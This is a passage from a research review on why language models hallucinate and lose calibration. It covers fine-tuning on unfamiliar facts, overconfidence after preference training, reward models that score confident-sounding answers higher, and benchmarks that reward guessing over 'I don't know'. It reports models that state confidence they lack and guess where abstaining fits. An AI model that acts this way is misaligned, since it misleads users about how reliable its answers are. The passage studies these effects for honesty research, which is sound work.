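Gekhman and colleagues measured what happens to old knowledge. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at what a model says when it never had the knowledge. They proposed that a model which can't connect an unfamiliar question to its answer can still learn what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. The best it can do is a "blind guess" that ignores the question:

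$$P_{\mathrm{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i).$$

Here $s_i$ is the training signal for example $i$, such as its target answer, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. The distribution $P_{\mathrm{unf}}$ is the single distribution over answers that minimizes the total loss on the unfamiliar examples.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. The answers to familiar questions were spread evenly in both sets. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards 25% for each letter, and the second model's moved towards 50% B and 50% C.

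They found the same pattern with written answers to trivia questions. A model fine-tuned on unfamiliar examples with specific answers made up specific answers, while a model whose unfamiliar examples said "I don't know" increasingly said that. This helps explain why a made-up answer looks like a real one. If the biographies of obscure people used in fine-tuning are full of dates and employers, the model will probably include such details in biographies of people it doesn't know.

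The effect of reinforcement learning, the remedy that Schulman and Goldberg proposed, depends on how the scoring treats abstention. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a correct answer and subtracted 3 for a wrong one, so a blind guess on a four-choice question scored an average of −1.75 points. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, and increasingly abstained when it lost none. If developers use a model to do the scoring, the effect also depends on that model. When Kang and colleagues trained scoring models on unfamiliar examples that were all correct, these models tended to rate unfamiliar answers as correct whether or not they were.

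### New facts or too much training

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the damage was just overfitting, since fifty passes is far more than most developers would use. They removed the Unknown examples and trained on the rest. At the best stopping point, this made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the models trained without Unknown examples had lost little accuracy, while the others had lost much more. Neither long training nor the presence of new facts that the model had not yet learned was therefore enough to cause the damage by itself.

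Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with newer Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested on other facts that the base model knew well. For the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93% within two passes through the training data, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. With only known facts in the training data, accuracy stayed high and ended at 96%. When they updated only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, the model learned just 1% of the unknown facts and accuracy on the test facts ended at 93%.

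Fine-tuning on longer answers may do harm sooner. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B for three passes on detailed human-written answers. With a tenth of the data, 56.5% of the claims in the model's biographies were true, and with all of it, 50.2%. When they first removed the claims the base model was least certain about, adding data made the biographies more truthful, but an AI judge rated them less helpful. This effect differs somewhat from the one Gekhman and colleagues found, because the claims in a biography aren't fixed in advance. A model's accuracy can fall because it includes more obscure details, even if it has forgotten nothing.

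The damage also depends on whether the fine-tuning data includes known facts of the same type as the unknown ones, so the overall share of unknown facts can be a poor guide to it. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with a birth year, death year, university and major. They taught some of these facts to Qwen2.5-1.5B by further pretraining, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of known and unknown ones. When all the training examples about one attribute, such as the major, were unknown, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Even a few unknown examples did severe damage if there were no known examples of the same type. With known examples alongside them, accuracy fell slowly until unknown ones dominated. They also ran their key experiments on larger models, up to Qwen2.5-32B.

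### A habit of guessing or damaged memory

A model could get old facts wrong because it has learned to guess, because it has run out of room for facts, or because new facts disturb similar old ones. Kaplan and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by teaching a model which countries various made-up places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. Learning a million realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning random labels lowered it by no more than 4 points at any scale.

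Kaplan and colleagues also replaced parts of the realistic names with random characters. With 10,000 new facts, the loss grew with the names' resemblance to real city names, from 2.1 points for random labels to 3.8, 7.2 and then 10.3 for fully realistic names. They measured resemblance as the similarity of the base model's internal representations before fine-tuning.

They explain this with a simple model of memory, in which each place has a vector $k$ and each country a vector $u$. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, its score for country $y$ as the location of Milan changes by about

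$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\, k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average country vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor is the overlap between the two places. It is large for Bergadena and Milan, so learning about Bergadena also pushes Milan towards Greece. With a random label the overlap is smaller, and Milan mostly stays in Italy.

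The results are strong evidence against lack of room as the explanation, since a million random labels did so little harm. Kaplan and colleagues also treat them as evidence against the guessing habit, because both kinds of place give a model equal practice at answering questions it doesn't know. This argument is less convincing, because a model might learn to guess only about strings that look like "Loc_fcfb46ee", and the test covered only places the model had known. The experiment explains how a model loses knowledge it had, as with Milan, but not why it would invent a birthday for someone it had never known.

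In other proposed mechanisms, new learning also interferes with old facts. Dang and colleagues found that training on unknown facts weakened the model's attention to the person's name in a question, so it relied more on the surrounding words. Including a small amount of known data late in training largely repaired this. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes a "priming" effect, in which a model applies a newly learned fact in unrelated contexts, and reports two methods that reduce it by 50 to 95%.

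If interference is the cause, developers may not need to avoid new facts altogether. Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier snapshot. This reduced the loss on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new ones.

### Ordinary training data and base models

Real fine-tuning data contains fewer unknown facts than the data used in most of these experiments. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, examined 3,468 examples from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. They broke each answer into separate claims and, for each claim that required knowledge, asked the base model Qwen3-4B five questions. By their test, the model could consistently recall 79.4% of these claims, so about a fifth were unknown.

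Fine-tuning on a realistic mix of known and unknown facts seems to cause only a modest loss of old knowledge. When Gekhman and colleagues kept the natural proportions of their questions, with 36% Unknown, accuracy fell only from 43.5% to 41.8% after 50 passes. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions and answers. Its accuracy on known facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%, although that was 7.4 points below the best level in any of their runs. Gekhman and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3 tried to avoid the problem by aligning its fine-tuning examples with what the model had learned in pretraining.

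Fine-tuning can't be the origin of falsehoods in base models. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. At first the models learned only how common each birthplace or employer was overall. As soon as they began to learn facts about individuals, they also became overconfident about people who were not in the training data. This is worse than the idealised birthday model, which spreads its probability evenly over the possible dates when it can't know a birthday. Gao's broader argument covers base models too, since pretraining also teaches a model to imitate writers who know things it doesn't. But Schulman's remedy of choosing better example answers comes too late to prevent these errors.

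### Matching the answers to the model

If Schulman was right, a model should make up less when its example answers contain only facts it knows. Becker and colleagues tried the simplest way to arrange this, which is to use the base model's own answers as examples, but it didn't help, presumably because the base model makes things up too. They had more success when they removed the claims that the model couldn't recall and replaced an answer with a refusal if too little remained. Wikipedia supported 36.0% of the claims in Qwen3-4B's biographies after training on the original answers and 56.2% after training on the rewritten ones. But training on the rewritten answers also raised refusals from 4 to 252 of the 500 requests and halved the total number of supported claims.

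The rewritten data contained refusals, which alone could explain the improvement. Becker and colleagues therefore trained three more models on the same prompts, each with 302 refusals and 1,777 answers, and varied only which claims the answers kept.

| Known share of the claims that require knowledge | Supported claims in biographies | Refusals out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 |
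| 0% | 39.1% | 4 |

Two models trained on the same number of example refusals refused 214 times and 4 times. A model can probably learn from such examples where its knowledge ends only if the other training answers stay within that knowledge. The difference in refusals is better evidence that models learn a habit of guessing than the loss of old facts is, because it concerns whether the model answers at all. The models trained on answers with 0% and 50% known claims did about equally well, so the harm does not seem proportional to the share of unknown claims, although Gekhman and colleagues found that it was. The comparison covers only one base model, and the answers with more known claims were also somewhat longer.

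Matching the examples to the model has a drawback, since the model trained on rewritten answers also refused more questions that it could have answered, and even some requests for creative writing. Other training methods can produce similar gains. For OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published each stage of its training, the share of supported claims in biographies was 30.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 51.8% after preference training and reinforcement learning. The share was 47.3% after fine-tuning the same base model on matched answers alone.

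## Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains two histograms that most later papers on this subject cite. OpenAI gave the model multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer letter. It then grouped the letters by probability and checked how often the letters in each group were correct. For the base model, probability and accuracy matched almost exactly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training, which included reinforcement learning, the ECE rose to 0.074.

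GPT-4's calibration error was ten times larger after post-training, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was still only about 7 percentage points. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions were right 93% of the time when its confidence averaged 96%. GPT-3.5's answers with similar confidence were right only 55% of the time. This comparison doesn't include GPT-4's base model, so it can't show what post-training changed.

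OpenAI did not continue the practice. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Most of the later evidence therefore comes from open models, whose developers often release both the base model and a post-trained "instruct" version.

### Why a base model should be calibrated

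Pretraining does not explicitly train a model to estimate its confidence, so it is not obvious why a base model's confidence should match its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation based on the training loss. Confidence here again means the share of sampled answers with the same meaning as the most common one.

Suppose a base model has 70% confidence on a large set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss by making its favourite answer a little less likely, in every wording. To do this, it multiplies the probability of each wording by a factor $e^{\tau}$, with $\tau$ below zero, and rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If $q$ is the confidence and $a$ the accuracy, the average loss changes by

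$$\log\left(1 - q + q\,e^{\tau}\right) - \tau a.$$

At $\tau = 0$ the slope of this expression is $q - a$, which is 0.1 here, so lowering $\tau$ slightly reduces the loss. The loss is lowest when confidence falls to 60%. This argument applies at every level of confidence, while the birthday theorem's argument for a small δ has the same form but covers only a single threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

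The rest of their explanation is partly conjecture. They assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Whether this one is easy depends on what the model can predict before it starts writing. An answer that means Paris might begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The", so the model must adjust its probabilities from the first token to make Paris less likely. It can do so only if it can already predict how often it will answer Paris, but it doesn't have to predict whether Paris is right.

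The theory applies only to training with cross-entropy, the loss used in pretraining and in fine-tuning on example answers. It gives no reason to expect calibration after training on preferences or rewards. It also requires questions that resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

### Tests on base and instruct models

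Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions, including SimpleQA, and sampled 50 answers to each question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. This held even for models with fewer than a billion parameters, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many instruct models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

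Comparing a base model with its instruct version doesn't show which stage of post-training worsened calibration. Mistral-7B, however, was tested at three stages: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version that then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, since only DPO uses a different kind of loss. However, the result comes from a single model family, and DPO is closely related to RLHF but not the same method.

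Step-by-step reasoning can worsen calibration even without post-training. Base models were calibrated on mathematics problems when they had to answer at once, but became underconfident when they worked through the problems first. Suppose 60% of a model's sampled solutions to each problem reach the right answer and the others scatter over many wrong ones. Its confidence is 60%, but its most common answer is always right, so its accuracy is 100%. The theory accounts for the effect of reasoning because a model that needs to work out a solution can't predict its final answer beforehand. Instruct models that reasoned were underconfident on the easier problems and overconfident on the harder ones.

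Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism directly. They trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's own answers from the question alone. Across five model sizes and three answer styles, the models whose answers were easier to predict were better calibrated.

Sampling measures confidence for only one wording of a question. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, found that paraphrasing the question considerably changed the distribution of some models' answers. Sampling across several paraphrases better indicated which answers were right.

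### Instruction tuning and the chat format

Instruct models usually receive questions in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Researchers had almost always tested them this way, so the format could have caused some of the miscalibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the effect of the chat format from that of post-training. It tested six base models on MMLU questions with a plain prompt, then their instruct versions with the same prompt, and finally the instruct versions in the chat format.

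| Model | ECE, base | ECE, instruct, plain prompt | ECE, instruct, chat format | Accuracy, base to instruct in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 63% to 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 74% to 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 68% to 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 81% to 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 49% to 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 73% to 74% |

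On average, instruction tuning raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points and accuracy by 3.7, and the chat format added another 2.7 points to ECE and 1.1 to accuracy. The gain in accuracy did not make up for the loss of calibration, since all six models had worse Brier scores after tuning. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

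Instruction tuning harmed calibration by very different amounts. It added about 2 points of ECE to Llama 3.1 70B and 32 to Gemma 3 4B, and within each family it harmed the larger model less. Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.42 in the chat format, the same as a model would have if it were right 58% of the time and put 100% on every letter it chose, so its probabilities showed almost no doubt about any answer. Because the harm differs so much between developers and sizes, it probably depends on details of the training that a label such as "RLHF" doesn't capture. "Instruction tuning" here covers everything between the base model and the release, so the experiment can't show which stage caused the harm.

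Base models' good calibration also doesn't extend to the confidence they state. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models for a percentage for each answer option, the six base models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.39. Post-training raised the average to 0.61 for the instruct models in the chat format.

### More confidence in its own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the model's earlier chat message or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. They measured its confidence by the probability it assigned to the word "true", by the percentage it stated, and by its choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". Confidence was higher by an average of 16, 18 and 27 percentage points respectively when the answer appeared in the model's own message.

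They did this with all four options for each question, including ones the model would never have chosen. The four options exclude each other, so the confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total was 135% to 243% when the answers came from the user, and 198% to 315% when they appeared as the model's own.

The effect also appeared in mathematics problems and open-ended questions, and in GPT-5.2, where the phrases gave the largest difference, 22 points. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would have the opposite effect and make the user's answers seem more reliable. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that it is correct. The prompts also differed slightly in wording ("your answer" and "the answer"), so ownership may not explain the whole gap.

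One proposed remedy, which requires no further training, is to present the model's answer as the user's and then ask the model how confident it is in that answer. A developer could use this to decide which answers to withhold, but it doesn't make the original answer sound less confident.

### Reward models that prefer high confidence

If the reward model used in RLHF gives higher scores to confident-sounding answers, a language model can easily raise its score by being overconfident. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this by adding a line such as "Confidence: 9" to pairs of answers that differed in quality. When two copies of an answer differed only in stated confidence, the reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better answer stated low confidence and the worse one high confidence,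 the reward models scored the worse answer higher much more often than without the added lines.

The results are less clear than the paper suggests on whether this bias also makes trained models less calibrated. In Leng and colleagues' experiments, ordinary RLHF lowered the ECE of stated confidence for Llama3-8B in 9 of 12 comparisons and hardly changed it for Mistral-7B, although they write that RLHF worsened calibration.

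The results for Llama3-8B on school mathematics problems help explain this. When the model reasoned step by step, its accuracy was 55% before RLHF and 74% after, while ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was accuracy plus ECE, or about 98% before RLHF and nearly 100% after. The model became slightly more confident and much more accurate, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank. ECE can therefore fall even when confidence rises, and it can also rise when answers improve.

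A variant of the experiment gives better evidence for the mechanism. Ordinary RLHF prompts don't ask for a confidence score, so the reward model has few chances to reward high ones. When Leng and colleagues added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, Llama3-8B's ECE was higher after RLHF than before in 9 of 12 comparisons. They then retrained the reward model to give higher scores for high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. With the same prompts and the new reward model, ECE on a test of common-sense questions was 0.12 instead of 0.22, and it was lower in all six tests with direct answers. For Mistral-7B, adding the request had mixed effects.

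Even before RLHF, these models' stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On the common-sense questions, its AUROC was 0.59 before RLHF and 0.58 after, where 0.5 is chance, so RLHF can't have made stated confidence much less informative.

### Preference collapse

A second proposed cause of overconfidence is "preference collapse", the explanation given in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025). When most judges prefer one answer, preference training tends to push a model towards giving that answer nearly always, rather than in proportion to the share of judges who prefer it.

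The usual RLHF objective allows this. It maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by a number $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model. Suppose 70% of judges prefer answer A to answer B and the starting model gives both equally often. A standard reward model learns a difference in reward of $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. The best policy under the objective then chooses A over B with probability

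$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(A)+\pi(B)} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.85/\beta}}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the model gives A 70% of the time, like the judges. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives A 99.98% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues argue that this collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, right or wrong. The explanation fits Gemma 3 4B's near-total certainty and the difference between the Mistral-7B versions. But they didn't vary the amount of collapse to see whether overconfidence changed with it. They also chose four models for their notably poor calibration, and left out Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B partly because it was decently calibrated in their tests, so their results are a poor guide to how common the problem is.

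Fine-tuning on the answers to 3,000 multiple-choice questions largely restored the models' calibration, lowering their expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07. Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points, and judges liked the models' answers about as much as before. Heavier fine-tuning raised the Llama model's accuracy from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was then 0.09, even with a penalty for miscalibration. So fine-tuning can reduce a model's overconfidence without undoing what preference training taught it, at least on multiple-choice questions.

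### Recovering calibration by rescaling

A simpler repair leaves the model alone and corrects its probabilities afterwards. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores $z_i$ for the answer options by a number $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose a model gives one letter 94% and each of the other three 2%. With $T = 2$, the first letter falls to about 70% and the others rise to about 10% each. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Developers choose the $T$ that works best on questions with known answers.

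If preference training mainly sharpens a model's probabilities, one well-chosen $T$ should restore calibration. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, using multiple-choice questions and the same four model families as Xiao and colleagues. They chose $T$ using either similar questions or Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers.

| Model | ECE without rescaling | T from Alpaca | T from similar questions |
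|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

With similar questions, a single number removed more than 80% of the error in the Llama and Mistral models and about half in Vicuna and OLMo. With Alpaca, it made two of the four models worse. Overconfidence therefore varies with the kind of question, which is a serious problem for a chatbot that receives all kinds.

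Developers can also rescale stated confidence. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), GPT-5-mini had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.329 on the Humicroedit dataset. Using 1,000 labelled examples to fit a curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy reduced the ECE to 0.031. But the Brier score improved only from 0.337 to 0.235, slightly better than the 0.25 that stating 50% for every answer would have scored. After rescaling, stated confidence matched accuracy on average but was little help in judging whether a particular answer was correct.

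A better test of lasting damage is whether a model's probabilities still separate right answers from wrong ones. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025) reported that chat models' probabilities are miscalibrated but still predict correctness on multiple-choice questions. In that setting, post-training seems to distort the probability values more than it removes the information they carry about correctness.

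### How much this explains

Loss of calibration can't explain why models produce false content in the first place, since a calibrated base model already makes up birthdays. After preference training, the same model might give one date every time. Its answers are no less accurate than before, but a user who asks again may take the repetition as a sign that the model knows the answer.

Much of the evidence also comes from multiple-choice tests, which may exaggerate how much post-training harms calibration. Jin and colleagues also measured their four models' calibration on open-ended trivia questions, by grouping sampled answers. Without any correction, the calibration errors were 0.05 for the Llama model, 0.14 for Vicuna, and 0.07 for both OLMo and Mistral. Mistral's error was less than a quarter of its error on multiple-choice questions, though the questions and measures differ, so the numbers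 aren't strictly comparable. But Nakkiran and colleagues found overconfident instruct models on open-ended questions, so the problem isn't confined to multiple-choice tests.

It is also uncertain how much of the loss of calibration comes from training on human preferences. Post-training now often includes reinforcement learning on right-wrong rewards, which also encourages a model to commit to an answer. The GPT-4 histograms and the six-model comparison don't separate these stages. The three Mistral-7B versions and the experiments by Leng and colleagues do isolate preference training, but their results differ. DPO made the probabilities less calibrated, while ordinary RLHF often improved the ECE of stated confidence.

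Kalai and colleagues would object that a model that learns to abstain should lose calibration in their sense. Abstentions can also distort calibration measured by grouping sampled answers. If a model says "I don't know" in all 50 samples, the largest group has a share of 100% but doesn't match the right answer. Unless researchers set abstentions aside, a model that always abstains will look extremely overconfident.

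This objection doesn't apply to the multiple-choice results, because those tests compare the probabilities of the answer letters and "I don't know" is not one of the options. A model that put 100% on wrong letters was overconfident about the answers, whatever it might have said in a conversation. Abstention can't explain the higher ECEs in the GPT-4 histograms or in the six-model comparison, although it could account for some of the change in open-ended tests.

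### What this implies for training honesty

Base models have a usable measure of their own uncertainty for short factual answers, so training for honesty doesn't have to create one. Developers can try to preserve it during preference training by using better reward models or a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. They can also use the base model's confidence to correct that of the post-trained version. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe a method by Luo and colleagues (2025) that does this without labelled answers.

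Users never see a model's probabilities, so restoring them is not enough. A chatbot that gives a birthday 1% probability and then states it without a hedge is perfectly calibrated if such dates are right 1% of the time. Training also has to teach the model to hedge or abstain when its probability is low, and one way to attempt this is to reward accurate stated confidence. This is easier to learn if preference training hasn't already pushed the probability of the guess close to 100%. Developers can check for this by comparing a model's AUROC, as well as its ECE, before and after each stage of post-training. If only the ECE has worsened, rescaling the probabilities may be enough to set a sensible threshold for abstaining. If the AUROC has fallen too, no threshold on the new probabilities will separate guesses from known facts as well as the old probabilities did.

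## Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Even a model with perfectly calibrated probabilities needs a rule for when to guess. Suppose its best answer to a question has a 30% chance of being right. Under right-wrong grading, a correct answer scores 1 point and both errors and abstentions score 0, so guessing scores 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" scores 0. If the grader subtracts a point for each error, guessing scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so abstaining is better.

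If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and an error costs $L$ points, answering beats abstaining when

$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

Kalai and colleagues use penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

| Penalty for an error | Threshold for answering | Average score of a 30% guess | Average score of an 80% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
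| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

OpenAI's 2025 preprint pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2. This is a misprint, since a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of 67%.

A grader can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving $t$ points for an abstention. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, answering scores higher on average only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. C. K. Chow worked out this kind of rule in 1970 for recognition systems that can reject an input. Some school and university entrance exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers.

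Under right-wrong grading the threshold is zero, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer. The grader accepts at least one answer, and the number of possible answers is finite, so at least one of them must have some chance of being right. For example, a birthday picked at random earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

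The proof assumes that abstentions always score zero, so it doesn't cover questions for which "unknown" is the correct answer, as in some tests of social bias. It also doesn't explain confident tone, since a hedged guess earns the same mark as a sure one. Right-wrong grading rewards a model for naming a specific date instead of "sometime in autumn", but any reward for sounding sure must come from something else, such as training on human preferences.

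### What popular tests reward

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four influential sources to find out how common right-wrong grading is. Two of the sources, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, were leaderboards that combine existing tests. The others were SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions.

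| Tests | How they score answers | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH (hardest level), Omni-MATH | Match with the correct result | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Multiple choice or match with the correct answer | None |
| IFEval | Automatic checks that the model followed instructions | None |
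| SWE-bench | The software fix passes its tests | None |
| WildBench | A language model gives a mark from 1 to 10 | Partial |

Even WildBench may reward guessing. Its grading instructions give 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair response that may contain factual errors or hallucinations, so "I don't know" could score lower than an invented answer.

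Ten tests are a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues chose them for their influence. HELM contains hundreds of other tests, some of which accept "I don't know". Among developers, one exception is Anthropic, whose report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error. Under that rule, answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct.

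Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this can't replace a penalty for wrong answers, because a model that gets every question wrong while stating 0% confidence has no calibration error.

### Open rubrics and four frontier models

Most tests that do penalise errors don't tell the model about the penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which state in the question how the grader will score errors and abstentions. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. This allows a single model to score best under every scoring rule, whereas if the rule isn't stated, a cautious model will score best under one rule and a bolder model under another.

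They tested the idea on the SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise it says "I don't know". The table shows each score without the method and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Score at penalty 1, scoring not stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Score at penalty 1, scoring stated |
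|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first two columns of scores also give the error rates, because the score at penalty 1 is accuracy minus the error rate. The method lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% and its error rate from 44% to 14%. It removed about four errors for every correct answer it lost, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

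With open rubrics, the method improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. But much of this improvement came from the penalty itself, since at penalty 1 the method also helped when the question didn't mention the scoring. For GPT-5, stating the rule raised the score from 0.05 to 0.18, the method alone raised it to 0.28, and the two together raised it to 0.30. When errors carried no penalty, Kalai and colleagues used a different version of the method, in which the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The small gains in the "told to guess" column come from this version, so they don't show that a model can abstain without losing accuracy.

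Claude Opus 4.5 is the clearest example of how abstaining lowers a model's score under right-wrong grading. When the question didn't mention scoring, it abstained about a third of the time and had the lowest accuracy of the four models, 37%. When it was told to guess, its accuracy rose to 46%, close to that of GPT-5 and Grok 4.

In all but one case, the models abstained more often when the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. To score above zero at penalty 3, a model needs more than three correct answers for every error, and at penalty 9 it needs more than nine. Without the method, all four models scored below zero at both penalties, so they would have done better to answer "I don't know" to every question. The scores don't show whether the models overestimated their chances of being correct or had accurate estimates but failed to act on them.

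In other tests, stating the stakes in the prompt affected models even less. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 frontier models on questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, and told them they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for an error. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 100, a model that answers everything and is right 90% of the time averages −9.1 points per question. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) found that raising the threshold in the prompt from 65% to 85% reduced the share of trivia questions a model answered by only 2 percentage points.

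### Whether scoring makes models guess

The arithmetic proves that right-wrong grading favours guessing, but not that models guess because of it. The SimpleQA experiment can't settle this either, because all four models were already trained. It shows which method a developer would prefer under each scoring rule, but doesn't examine any decision a developer actually made.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests encourage guessing indirectly. Developers use test scores to choose training data, model designs and training methods, so over time they keep whatever makes models score well, including a readiness to guess. A test can't directly change a model that never trains on it, and OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

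Accuracy scores may well push developers towards models that guess, but other goals can evidently outweigh them. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although the older o4-mini, which guesses far more, was slightly more accurate on SimpleQA. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 although its abstentions lowered its accuracy on the same test by 9 points.

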